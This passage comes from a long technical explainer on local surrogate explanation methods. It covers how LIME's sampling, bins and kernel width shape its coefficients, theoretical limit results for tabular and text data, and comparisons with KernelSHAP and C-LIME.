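Where to place the boundaries is a separate design choice. Quartile boundaries depend on how the customers' ages are distributed, so one will fall on the black box's threshold of 40 only by chance. Sokol and Flach propose fitting a decision tree, which places boundaries where the predictions change. On a dataset of house prices, a tree with 80 regions grouped similar prices together better than quartile bins that produced 441 regions. On diabetes data, the tree needed 224 regions to do better than quartile bins that produced 428. The experiment used the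 true outcomes in place of a black box's predictions. It shows that trees find better boundaries, but not that people understand the resulting explanations better. A reader may still prefer a familiar range to one that begins at 37.4.

### Patterns that no single piece contains

Better boundaries, patches and fills can't fix every explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in 2016 that the presence or absence of superpixels could not explain a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture. If LIME fills a patch with its mean colour, the patch is still sepia, and the model's score may not change. If LIME fills patches with grey, the score might fall a little for each one, and every patch would get a similar small coefficient. LIME would need a separate component for the tone, which a program could switch off by restoring ordinary colours, but someone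 would have to suspect the tone before adding it.

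## Which neighbours should the surrogate be fitted to?

Once the pieces of the input are chosen, the sampler and the kernel define what "local" means. The sampler determines which altered copies exist, and the kernel determines how much each one counts. Ten identical copies with weight 0.1 have the same effect on the fit as one copy with weight 1, so weights can partly make up for a sampler that strays far from the input, but they can't supply copies that the sampler never drew. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, considers the neighbourhood particularly critical for tabular data.

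### Where the samples land

*On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes LIME as drawing samples from a normal distribution centred on the input. For tables, however, the package by default picks a bin for each column at random, in proportion to how often that bin occurs in the training data, according to a copy of its source code, *lime tabular*. With quartile bins, each has about a 25% chance. A 38-year-old on a low income and an 80-year-old on a high one therefore get altered copies from the same distribution, and only the masks and weights differ.

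If a user turns binning off, the package draws each number from a normal distribution centred on the column's mean. The "sample_around_instance" setting moves the centre to the input, but in the copied code it works only when binning is off. A user who switches it on and changes nothing else still gets samples from the whole dataset. LIME's documentation also lists Latin hypercube sampling, which covers each column's range more evenly but does not bring the samples closer to the input.

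### How little the default weights do

With a binned table, the squared distance D² is simply the number of columns in which the copy's bin differs from the input's. Copies aged 46 and 75 are therefore equally far from a 38-year-old. The weight is

exp(−D²/2ν²),

where ν is the kernel width as the package defines it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the default as ν = √(0.75d) for a table with d columns. The source code sets ν = 0.75√d instead, and the documentation agrees with the code. For a copy that differs in every column, D² equals d, and d cancels out:

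- with the printed width, the weight is exp(−d/1.5d) = exp(−2/3) = 0.51;
- with the package's width, it is exp(−d/1.125d) = exp(−8/9) = 0.41.

So the package's figure is 0.41 regardless of the number of columns in the table. The slip does not affect Garreau and von Luxburg's theorems, which hold for any positive width. But similar mistakes are easy to make when copying settings between papers and software. The package's default corresponds to σ = 1.06√d in the 2016 article's formula, exp(−D²/σ²), because the code takes the square root of the exponential.

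The table below gives the weights for ten columns with four equally likely bins each. Its last column shows a much narrower kernel, with ν = 1.

| Columns in a different bin | Share of samples | Package default | Printed default | ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 28% | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
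| 10 | 5.6% | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

LIME's samples include almost no close neighbours of the input. Apart from the original row, which LIME always includes, a set of 5,000 samples will probably contain none that differ from the input in fewer than two columns. The default weights do little to correct this. A given column matches the input's bin in 25% of the samples, and the weights raise the matching samples' share of the total weight to only 26.7%, or 25.6% in a table with 30 columns. The surrogate is therefore close to an unweighted fit over the whole dataset, and it is local mainly because its masks record which columns match this input's bins.

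For images, the documentation gives a kernel width of 0.25 on the cosine distance. With the same formula, a copy that has lost half its superpixels gets a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost them all gets 0.0003. Nearly every copy loses about half its superpixels, so most get similar weights here too.

### Looking for the boundary first

Fitting the surrogate to samples from the whole dataset can hide a feature that matters only in one region. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) compare such features to splits near the leaves of a decision tree, which affect few cases, whereas a split at the root affects nearly all. They argue that LIME's sampling favours globally influential features, even when a local one decided the prediction.

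Their illustration uses 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, one per class, and a random forest that separates them. A linear surrogate's boundary is the line where its score equals 0.5. For three points in different parts of the picture, LIME's boundaries had similar slopes, although the forest's nearest boundary ran in a different direction each time. Each LIME boundary was roughly the line that divides the two crescents as a whole.

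Sampling closer to the input would not necessarily help. Suppose a bank's model returns only "accept" or "reject", and rejects everyone who earns less than 30,000. For an applicant who earns 20,000, every copy with an income between 18,000 and 22,000 is rejected, so a surrogate fitted to those copies gives income a coefficient of zero. Copies with incomes on both sides of 30,000 would show that the decision depends on income.

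Laugel and colleagues therefore look for the boundary before they sample. Their program generates points in a growing ball around the input until it finds one that the black box puts in another class. It then draws the training samples uniformly from a ball centred on that point, labels them with the black box, and fits the surrogate to those labels.

To test the result, they drew new points in a small ball around the original input and measured how well the surrogate separated the black box's two classes there. The score is an AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They averaged the score over the test set for each of three methods.

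| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Boundary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit-card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The paper reports a gain of 0.08 to 0.18 over both versions of LIME, but that range is correct only for the default kernel width. Against the tuned width, the gain is 0.01 to 0.15. A narrower kernel closed nearly the whole gap on the crescents but changed the score by at most 0.03 in either direction on the four real datasets, so the case for boundary sampling depends on the real datasets.

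Even there, part of the improvement may come from sampling a small region rather than from centring that region on the boundary. The new method differs from LIME in both ways, and Laugel and colleagues did not test a surrogate trained on a small ball around the input itself. An AUC also requires both classes in the test ball, so it is a poor measure for inputs far from any boundary. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius too small to reach the boundary is a problem.

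### Different neighbourhoods answer different questions

Someone refused a loan may want to know how they differ from similar applicants who were accepted, so it makes sense to sample near the boundary. A regulator who suspects discrimination may instead want to know whether a protected characteristic affects the scores of people well away from the boundary. Poyiadzi and colleagues use these two examples to argue that no single neighbourhood can suit everyone. Three of them, including Laugel, had also worked on the boundary method.

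They applied several local surrogate methods to the same prediction by a neural network, again on two crescents, and found that the samples each method used fell in very different places. They argued that researchers present all these methods as explaining a prediction, but rarely specify which question about the prediction each one answers. In their view, researchers had proposed solutions before defining the problem, and so had no basis for calling one explanation better than another.

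Boundary sampling at least has a clear target, the nearest part of the boundary. But Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that there is no rule for choosing the size of the ball, and that a single point may not be enough if the boundary surrounds the input on several sides. For example, either a pay rise or repaying a debt might get an applicant accepted. The nearest boundary point depends on how the program measures distance, so rescaling income from pounds to thousands of pounds could change which remedy the surrogate explains.

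The most useful step for someone running LIME is to write down the question first. To answer "What would have to change for this applicant to be accepted?", the user needs samples from both sides of the boundary. To answer "Which features raise this applicant's score compared with customers in general?", the user needs samples from the whole customer base, so LIME's weak default weights are less of a fault here than they seem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, identify the distribution of perturbed samples as the choice that defines "local" for LIME, and they want papers to report such assumptions along with the explanation.

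### Samples that could not exist

The surrogate is fitted to the black box's outputs on sampled inputs, many of which may be impossible. For tabular data, LIME samples each feature independently, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, even features that are highly correlated in the training data are uncorrelated in the samples.

Suppose that every real customer is in the same quartile for age and for years in work, so that the youngest quarter of customers also have the shortest careers. Real customers then fill only four of the 16 combinations of bins. Independent sampling spreads the copies evenly over all 16, so 75% of them fall in combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 40 years' experience. The black box's training data included no such people, so training did nothing to keep its scores for them sensible. A dishonest developer could also build a model that detects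 artificial samples and gives them innocuous outputs while treating real applicants differently.

Several methods use the training data to produce more plausible samples. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe two of them:

- LEAP estimates how many directions the data really vary in near the input. It projects the data onto that many dimensions, draws samples there as LIME would, and maps them back to the original columns before fitting the surrogate.
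- PALEX keeps a random subset of the input's values and replaces the others with values from the dataset. It gives more weight to samples that share frequent patterns with the input, meaning combinations of values that often occur together.

In the age example, LEAP would find that the two columns vary along a single line and draw samples near it. PALEX could still pair a young customer's age with someone else's long career, but the weights could then reduce that copy's influence.

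Other methods use models that learn how the data is distributed. ALIME uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Distances between the compressed rows may reflect similarity better than counts of mismatched bins. MeLIME draws its samples from a density estimate or a generative model fitted to the data. All these methods need data as well as access to the black box, and gaps in that data limit them. If the bank has few customers over 80, a density model will have little information about them.

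Realistic samples can also make the explanation credit a feature that the black box ignores. Suppose that the black box uses only years in work, and that being in the customer's own bin for that column adds 0.4 to the score. With independent samples, age sometimes changes alone and the score stays the same, so LIME gives years in work +0.4 and age zero. With perfectly realistic samples, the two columns always change together. No regression could then identify which one the black box uses, and ridge regression would give each about +0.2.

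Sarpong and Commey describe the same choice in terms of Shapley values. A program can replace the missing features with reference values regardless of which features it kept and what their values are, or it can average the black box's output over inputs consistent with the kept features. They note that the two approaches agree only when the features are mutually independent. Independent samples are usually better for checking whether a model uses a particular column, even though they can be unrealistic. Realistic samples are better for studying what the model predicts for the people it will be used on.

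### Choosing the kernel width

A user who keeps LIME's sampler can still narrow the kernel, but the earlier calculation for ten columns shows that this soon causes problems. At ν = 1, a sample that differs from the input in every column has a weight below 0.01. Even so, samples that match the input's bin in a given column carry only 35% of the total weight, because the sampler drew so few close neighbours. At ν = 0.5 that figure rises to 71%, but the 5,000 samples together then weigh only about 0.14, so the original row, which has a weight of 1, dominates the fit.

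A single row can't determine ten coefficients. The surrogate can match that row with the constant alone, and the package's ridge penalty is so much larger than the remaining weights that it pushes all ten coefficients towards zero. The surrogate then fits the input almost perfectly but explains nothing. This problem prompted a variant called s-LIME, which aims to make explanations more local without the collapse. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that the penalty begins to matter at small widths, and that their guarantees then require far more samples. They also show that a coefficient can vanish at particular widths.

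Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, treat the kernel width as a trade-off between adherence, which they measure by R², and stability. A wide kernel spreads weight over many samples, and regression coefficients vary less between runs when the inputs are widely spread. But a straight line fits a curve worse over a longer stretch, so R² falls as the kernel widens.

They tested this on a curve with one input variable, running LIME repeatedly at different kernel widths. As the kernel widened, average R² fell and average stability rose, though individual runs scattered around both trends. One input variable is the easiest case, and the trends may be less regular in a table with many columns.

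With OptiLIME, the user chooses a target R² and the program searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. If a width's R² is at or below the target, its score is that R². If R² exceeds the target, the score is the target minus the excess. With a target of 0.9, an R² of 0.95 scores 0.85 and an R² of 0.80 scores 0.80, so the best width gives exactly 0.9. Because each measurement is noisy, the program uses Bayesian optimization, which tries some random widths first and then uses the results to choose which widths to try next.

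Visani and colleagues applied it to a model of the risk of death over 20 years, trained on 79 features from 14,407 people in an American health survey. They explained the predictions for two people, with a target of 0.9. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. The program selected a narrower kernel for the younger person, probably because the model was less linear there, and that explanation was also less stable.

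The two searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop, while ordinary LIME takes a few seconds at most on tabular data. That delay is acceptable for a single patient's file but not for every payment a bank processes. Because the kernel widths differ, the two age coefficients also describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, so some of the gap between 3.56 and 0.79 may come from the kernel rather than from differences between the patients.

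OptiLIME automates the search, but the user still chooses the target R², and 0.9 has no special justification. A user who wants a more stable explanation can lower the target, though Visani and colleagues warn that the surrogate then averages over more of the model and becomes more global. A high R² also does not show that the samples were realistic.

Visani and colleagues also recommend dropping the ridge penalty. They argue that statisticians use it on noisy data, whereas LIME's targets are the exact outputs of the black box. In one of their plots, the penalty distorted the surrogate at a small kernel width. The argument works for their examples, where LIME fits the raw values. With the package's default bins, however, the same mask can produce different scores, which adds noise to the surrogate's targets. Without the penalty, a narrow kernel might then produce large, erratic coefficients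 instead of tiny ones.

### KernelSHAP's weights

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any black box, also fits a weighted linear regression to masks. As Poyiadzi and colleagues set out, a mask that keeps s of the d components gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s components out of d. With these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values. The next table compares them with LIME's default weights for a table with ten columns. Only the proportions within each column matter.

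| Components kept | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | infinite |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.41 | infinite |

LIME gives a copy less weight the more of the input it loses. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetrical, so with ten components, a copy that keeps one counts as much as a copy that keeps nine. These weights don't measure closeness to the input. They are larger for copies that isolate one component, either by keeping only that component or by removing only that component.

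The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the black box exactly on the original input and on the input with everything removed. KernelSHAP therefore has no anchoring gap. For the battery review, it sets the constant to 0.50, the black box's score with both words deleted. It gives "great" +0.30 and "terrible" −0.50, so the constant and the two weights add up to the full review's score of 0.30. The surrogate is wrong only on the two copies with one word each, where it is off by 0.10. The earlier weighted fit to the same scores missed the full review by 0.02.

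Garreau and von Luxburg also note that KernelSHAP, unlike LIME, does not sort numerical values into bins. Calculating KernelSHAP exactly requires every mask and, for each one, the black box's average output given the kept values, which is hard to estimate. Poyiadzi and colleagues note that the usual approximations assume independent features and a linear black box, and they question how close the results are to true Shapley values. Assuming independence also again allows impossible inputs, such as the 19-year-old with 40 years' experience.

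Users can therefore expect the two methods to disagree. Poyiadzi and colleagues ran both with default settings on one of a random forest's predictions from a census dataset and got conflicting explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The two methods fit the same black box on different samples with different weights, so they can disagree without either program having failed.

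## What do LIME's numbers measure on tabular data?

As the number of perturbed samples grows, LIME's coefficients on tabular data converge to fixed values, called the limit explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for these values under the package's default bins and weights. In their formula, the coefficient for "age between 30 and 45" is roughly the black box's average output for samples in that age range minus its average output for samples outside it, with the other columns varying over the whole dataset.

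### The theorem

In the analysis, every column has p equally likely bins (four by default), and the values within a bin follow the cut-off normal distribution described earlier. A sample that falls outside the input's bin in m columns gets the weight exp(−m/2ν²).

The theorem assumes that the black box's outputs are bounded, as they are for any model that returns probabilities. It also assumes that all columns are numerical and that the input lies within the range of the training data, so it does not cover a customer older than anyone in that data. The surrogate must include every column, which corresponds to LIME's feature-selection option "none", and be fitted by weighted least squares without the package's ridge penalty. Leaving out the penalty matters little when the kernel is wide. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear black box 100 times with 5,000 samples, the default penalty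 of 1 made no visible difference, while a penalty of 1,000 shrank the coefficients.

Under these assumptions, the coefficient of column j approaches

βⱼ = c^(−d) · { p²c²/(pc − 1) · E[π zⱼ f(x)] − pc/(pc − 1) · E[π f(x)] },

c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · exp(−1/2ν²).

Here d is the number of columns, x is a random sample and π is its weight. The mask entry zⱼ is 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the input in column j and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all the samples the program could draw.

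The proof starts from the standard solution of a weighted least-squares problem. Let Z be the matrix of masks, with an extra column of ones for the constant, W the diagonal matrix of weights, and y the list of the black box's outputs. The fitted coefficients are

β̂ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy.

Dividing ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy by the number of samples turns both into averages over independent samples, so by the law of large numbers they approach fixed values, Σ and Γ. The matrix Σ does not depend on the black box. Garreau and von Luxburg could invert it by hand because the program draws each column's bin separately and the weight is a product of one factor per column. The coefficients therefore approach β = Σ⁻¹Γ. The rest of the proof bounds how far errors in the two averages can move the coefficients.

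That bound is far too cautious for choosing a sample size. For ten columns, a black box with outputs between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires more than 10²⁰ samples. In tests on linear black boxes with 10 and 20 columns, 5,000 samples were enough for LIME's coefficients, averaged over 100 runs, to match the formula's predictions, although coefficients from single runs still varied around them.

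### A contrast between bins

The formula becomes easier to read when the samples are split into two groups. Let s = 1/(pc), which is the share of the total weight carried by samples in the input's bin for column j. Let A_same be the weighted average output of those samples, and A_other the weighted average output of the rest. The overall weighted average is then

A = s·A_same + (1 − s)·A_other,

and the theorem's formula reduces to

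βⱼ = (A_same − A)/(1 − s) = A_same − A_other.

With a very wide kernel, all the weights approach 1 and both averages become unweighted. Garreau and von Luxburg write the coefficient in this case in an equivalent form, as p/(p − 1) times the difference between the average output in the input's bin and the overall average. In the earlier example, the black box's average risk score is 0.8 for customers under 30, 0.5 between 30 and 45, 0.2 between 45 and 60, and 0.5 above 60. A 50-year-old's age coefficient is the score for that bin minus the average of the other three, or 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. A 25-year-old's is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4.

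The customer's income doesn't enter this calculation. With a very wide kernel, every customer between 45 and 60 gets −0.4 for age, whatever their other characteristics. A table with ten columns and four bins each can then produce only 40 different coefficients, one per bin, and LIME builds every customer's explanation from those 40. The default kernel comes close to this case because its weights barely favour matching samples. The numbers in an explanation therefore mostly describe the whole dataset, and the customer's bins determine which numbers appear.

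They are also very different from slopes. Suppose that the risk score rises steadily from 0.3 at age 30 to 0.7 at age 45 and still averages 0.5 over that range. For a 38-year-old, each extra year adds almost 0.03 to the score, but the age coefficient is still 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This zero doesn't mean that the applicant's age made no difference. A coefficient can show whether people in this age range score higher than other people, but not how the score would change if this applicant were a year older.

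### What the formula guarantees

In the limit, a column that the black box does not use gets a coefficient of zero. Changing an unused column does not change the output, and the program draws the other columns the same way whether or not that column matches, so A_same equals A_other. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on wine data with a model that ignored the last six columns, and the coefficients of those columns were zero apart from sampling noise. A column that the black box does use can also have a coefficient of zero.

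The limit explanation of the sum of two black boxes is the sum of their limit explanations, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For a random forest that averages the outputs of its trees, the limit explanation is therefore the average of the trees' limit explanations. Small changes in the black box also have small effects on the explanation. If two models' scores never differ by more than 0.01, each of the two averages used to compute a coefficient can differ by at most 0.01, so no coefficient can differ by more than 0.02.

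If the black box is additive, with one function for each column, LIME's coefficient for a column depends only on that column's function. The kernel width doesn't affect the coefficient for age, because all samples outside the input's age bin have their weights multiplied by the same factor, and the other columns contribute equally, on average, inside and outside the bin, so their contributions cancel.

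The program samples the columns independently, so removing a column from the surrogate does not change the limits of the remaining coefficients. In the two-word review, by contrast, dropping "dull" inflated the coefficient of "great" because LIME's text masks make the presence of one word depend on the presence of others.

### How a real effect can disappear

LIME can give a misleading explanation even when the black box is additive and linear in a column. Suppose the output is λ times the column's value, plus terms for the other columns, and the column's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The column's LIME coefficient is then λ times the difference between the average value in the input's bin and the average value in the other bins. The next table gives this coefficient for an input value of 1.

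| Number of bins | Bin containing 1 | Average in that bin | Average in the other bins | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 10 | 5 | −5 | 10λ |
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33λ |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 1 | −0.11 | 1.11λ |

With five bins, the input falls in the middle one and the bins on either side balance exactly, so even a column that changes the score by 100 points per unit gets a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with ten columns and 5,000 samples. For the same black box and the same input, the coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, and all ten were close to zero with five.

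A column with skewed values can still get a coefficient of zero when the number of bins is even and none is in the middle. Suppose that sampled incomes average 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 60,000 in the four quartile bins. For a customer in the third bin, the other three averages also come to 30,000, so income gets a coefficient of zero. If λ is positive, the coefficient is negative for a customer in the second bin, where the gap is 20,000 − 33,333, and positive for one in the top bin. The sign of the coefficient shows whether incomes in the customer's bin give higher scores, on average, than incomes in the other bins. It does not show whether a higher income would raise the score, because an extra pound changes the black box's score by the same amount for all three customers.

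KernelSHAP avoids this because it has no bins. Garreau and von Luxburg note that for a linear black box, KernelSHAP's coefficient is λ times the difference between the input's value and the column's average. Here the coefficient is λ. It can also be zero, but only when the input's value is exactly the average.

### Same box, same explanation

The sampler and the weights use only the input's bins, so inputs that share a bin in every column get the same explanation in the limit of many samples. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this for a model trained on the wine data. Their explanations for one wine and for another drawn at random from the same bins were indistinguishable after allowing for sampling noise.

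The surrogate therefore gives every point in the box the same score, even though the black box may score a 31-year-old and a 44-year-old very differently. The explanation can also jump at a bin boundary. In the four-bin example, an input value of −0.1 gets a coefficient of −3.33λ and an input value of 0.1 gets +3.33λ, although the black box's output barely changes between them. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain why earlier experiments found LIME's explanations unstable under small changes to the input.

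For users who care about the exact value, they recommend more bins or no bins. More bins narrow the ranges but leave fewer samples in the input's own bin. With 100 bins per column, only about 1% of the samples match the input in any one column, so their average is noisier.

### When the kernel width changes the sign

The width matters once columns interact. Suppose that a black box uses only age and income, and that being in the applicant's age bin raises the average score by 0.4 among people in her income bin but lowers it by 0.2 among everyone else. With a very wide kernel and four bins, a quarter of the samples share her income bin, so the age coefficient is

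0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2 = −0.05.

At ν = 0.5, samples in her income bin carry 71% of the weight, and the coefficient becomes +0.23. Both figures are correct contrasts, but the first averages over all customers, while the second gives more weight to people with incomes like hers. An applicant who wants to know about her own case probably needs the second.

Garreau and von Luxburg observed a change of sign on the wine data too. They explained one prediction of a kernel regressor, a model that scores an input by its similarity to stored examples, and varied LIME's kernel width. One of the first four columns had a negative coefficient at some widths and a positive one at others. They call this worrying, because a user sees the coefficients at only one width and would trust the sign. They advise using a large width, such as the default, where the coefficients have settled. This makes the sign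 more consistent, but it does so by measuring the contrast over the whole dataset.

They also state that every coefficient tends to zero as the kernel narrows. Their formula does not support this, because the limit explanation for a linear black box does not depend on the kernel width. As the kernel narrows, the formula approaches a comparison between samples in the input's own box and samples that leave that box in only one column. In the example above, the age coefficient would approach +0.4. The zeros in their plots probably reflect the collapse described earlier, since those runs used 1,000 samples and the default ridge penalty.

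### Why decision trees produce false signals

A decision tree divides the input space into rectangles and gives each a constant output, so its limit explanation is a sum of contributions from the rectangles. Garreau and von Luxburg calculated each rectangle's contribution and found that a rectangle can affect explanations of inputs far from it.

Their example has two columns with values between −10 and 10. They trained a tree on a function that is flat except for one bump, then explained three inputs. The first was close to the bump. The other two were far from it but fell in the same bin for the first column. LIME gave the first column a large positive coefficient for all three.

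A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are two columns with four bins each, and the black box returns 1 in one of the 16 cells and 0 everywhere else. For an input inside that cell, LIME gives each column +0.34 with the package's default kernel width. For an input that shares the cell's bin in the first column but not in the second, the first column still gets +0.22, even though changing that column alone would leave the output at 0. The input's distance from the cell makes no difference, because the kernel only counts mismatched bins.

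The +0.22 is accurate as a statement about all the samples. Samples in that bin of the first column score higher on average because some of them land in the box. The value is wrong only if read as a description of what the black box does near the input. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact with Gaussian kernels, which are smooth bumps rather than rectangles. They expect it to be less visible in tables with many columns, where an input rarely lines up with a bump in most columns, and they suggest that weights based on the actual values might reduce it.

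### An earlier analysis with different weights

Weights based on actual values cause a different problem, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had already found in *Explaining the Explainer*, the first theoretical analysis of LIME. They studied a simplified version of the software in which the black box was linear, the samples followed a single normal distribution, and each sample's weight depended on its straight-line distance from the input rather than on the number of mismatched bins.

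They proved that each coefficient approaches the black box's slope in that column multiplied by a factor that depends on the bin, the input and the kernel width. Columns with a slope of zero therefore get a coefficient of zero. But the factor varies so much between columns that the sizes of the coefficients are hard to compare. For example, the black box f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight unused columns, has slopes of equal size in x₁ and x₂, but at ν = 1 LIME's coefficients for them were about 11.4 and −4.1.

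At ν = 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero while the first did not. The weighted samples form a new bell curve centred between the average of the data and the input, and narrowing the kernel moves the centre towards the input. When the centre is at the midpoint of the input's bin, the samples outside the bin balance those inside, and the coefficient is zero. For a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the third quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.67. An input value of 0.5 falls in that bin, and its coefficient is zero at a kernel width of about 0.69.

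With the package's weights, this cannot happen to a linear black box, because the kernel width does not affect LIME's coefficients for it. The number of bins can still cancel a coefficient, and a user who checks several kernel widths would not notice.

### LIME without bins

Without bins, the coefficients can be slopes. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analysed a variant called C-LIME ("continuous LIME"). It draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the input, weights them equally, and fits a linear model to the raw values without a penalty.

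They proved that C-LIME has the same limit as SmoothGrad, a method that computes the black box's gradient at many points around the input and averages the results. Both approach

Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)) = E[∇f(a)],

where a is a random sample and Σ is now the covariance matrix of the samples. With one column, the left side is the familiar regression slope, the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. A result known as Stein's lemma shows that for normally distributed samples this equals the average gradient. SmoothGrad needs access to the gradients, whereas C-LIME reaches the same answer from the outputs alone.

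For the straight line with slope λ, C-LIME gives λ for every input because it has no bins to cancel the slope. It also works where the gradient at the input is zero, as in the earlier bank model with its threshold at 30,000. If C-LIME samples incomes with a standard deviation of 5,000, the smoothed slope is about 0.078 per thousand pounds for an applicant who earns 29,000. It is about 0.011 for one who earns 20,000, because few of the samples reach the threshold. The slope falls as the decision becomes more secure, as a local measure should.

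Agarwal and colleagues also proved that nearby inputs have similar limit explanations, so C-LIME has no jumps like those at the edges of bins. The guarantee weakens if the black box has steep gradients or if the samples lie very close to the input. The researchers tested small neural networks on simulated data, the finances of Polish companies and visits to online shops. The average distance between C-LIME's and SmoothGrad's explanations was small with 100 samples, far fewer than the theory requires. SmoothGrad needed fewer samples than C-LIME to give neighbouring inputs similar explanations, so gradients are still worth using when they are available.

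The equivalence holds for any invertible covariance matrix, which eases the earlier conflict between drawing realistic samples and assigning credit correctly. If the black box ignores age, age would still get a coefficient of zero in the limit, even if it is strongly correlated with years in work in the samples. Only a perfect correlation makes the matrix non-invertible. The argument requires normally distributed samples and numerical columns, and Agarwal and colleagues discarded the categorical columns from their data.

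With the bins turned off, the LIME package still differs from C-LIME, because it centres its default samples on the column averages and the kernel only partly corrects this. Suppose distances are in standard deviations and the table has ten columns. Weighting the bell curve of samples by the default kernel then gives another bell curve, centred only 15% of the way from the average customer to the applicant. The coefficients are therefore smoothed slopes for someone much closer to the average customer than to the applicant.

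Even with "sample_around_instance" switched on, the weighted samples have a spread of almost one standard deviation in every column. Narrowing the kernel to ν = 0.5 would reduce the spread to 0.45 standard deviations, but the ridge penalty would again shrink the coefficients toward zero. C-LIME avoids this problem because it can draw its samples close to the input.

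## What do LIME's numbers measure on text and images?

LIME's coefficients also converge to fixed values on text and images as the number of perturbed samples grows. The proofs follow the same steps as for tables, but the values differ because the package draws its masks differently. With a wide kernel, an image patch's coefficient is the average change in the score from restoring the patch to an image with about half of its other patches masked. A word's coefficient depends on how the scores of copies of the text that contain the word differ from the scores of copies that contain other words.

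### What deleting words measures

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, studied the package's default text explainer, leaving out only its selection of words. In a document with d distinct words, each copy loses s of them at random, with every s from 1 to d equally likely. The copy gets the weight

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))²/2ν²),

where the kernel width ν is 0.25 by default. The weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted, not on the length of the document.

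For any black box with bounded outputs, the coefficient of word j approaches

βⱼ = A·E[π f(x)] + B·E[π zⱼ f(x)] + C·Σ E[π zₖ f(x)].

Here x is a random copy of the document, zⱼ is 1 if word j is still in it and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all other words k. The constants A, B and C depend only on d and ν.

The formula for tables had no such sum over the other components. The formula for text needs it because words tend to be kept or removed together. In a long document, copies that keep "great" also keep about two-thirds of the other words on average, while copies that lose "great" keep only about one-third. Simply comparing the two groups would attribute to "great" the effects of all the words that tend to be kept with it.

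For long documents and wide kernels, the formula simplifies to

βⱼ ≈ 3 · (average score of copies with word j − the same average for a typical word).

The factor of 3 is easy to check on a black box that returns 1 if "great" is present and 0 if not. Its output averages 1 over copies that contain "great". Over copies that contain another given word, it averages about 2/3, because about 2/3 of those copies also contain "great". The difference is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives "great" the correct coefficient of 1.

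The default kernel is sometimes too narrow for the coefficients to settle. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They note that there is no principled way to choose the width.

### A linear model on a four-word review

Many text classifiers receive TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document but rare in the whole collection. To compute them, a program multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the document by

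log((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1,

where N is the number of documents in the collection and Nⱼ the number that contain the word. It then divides all the values by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1. Deleting one word therefore raises the values of the words that remain.

Mardaoui and Garreau considered a black box that multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For long documents and wide kernels, they found that LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of its weight and its TF-IDF value in the original document. The factor exceeds 1 because the word's TF-IDF value is higher in the shortened copies that keep it than in the original.

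If all four words in the review "Great sound, terrible battery" are equally rare, each has a TF-IDF value of 0.5. This value rises to 0.58 when three words are left, 0.71 when two are left and 1 when only one is left. A black box that gives "great" a weight of +1, "terrible" a weight of −2 and the other two words a weight of 0 scores the full review at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and an empty one at 0. The exact formula gives the LIME coefficients below.

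| Word | Weight × TF-IDF | Effect on the full review | LIME, default width | LIME, wide kernel | The 1.36 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | +0.50 | +0.65 | +0.74 | +0.80 | +0.68 |
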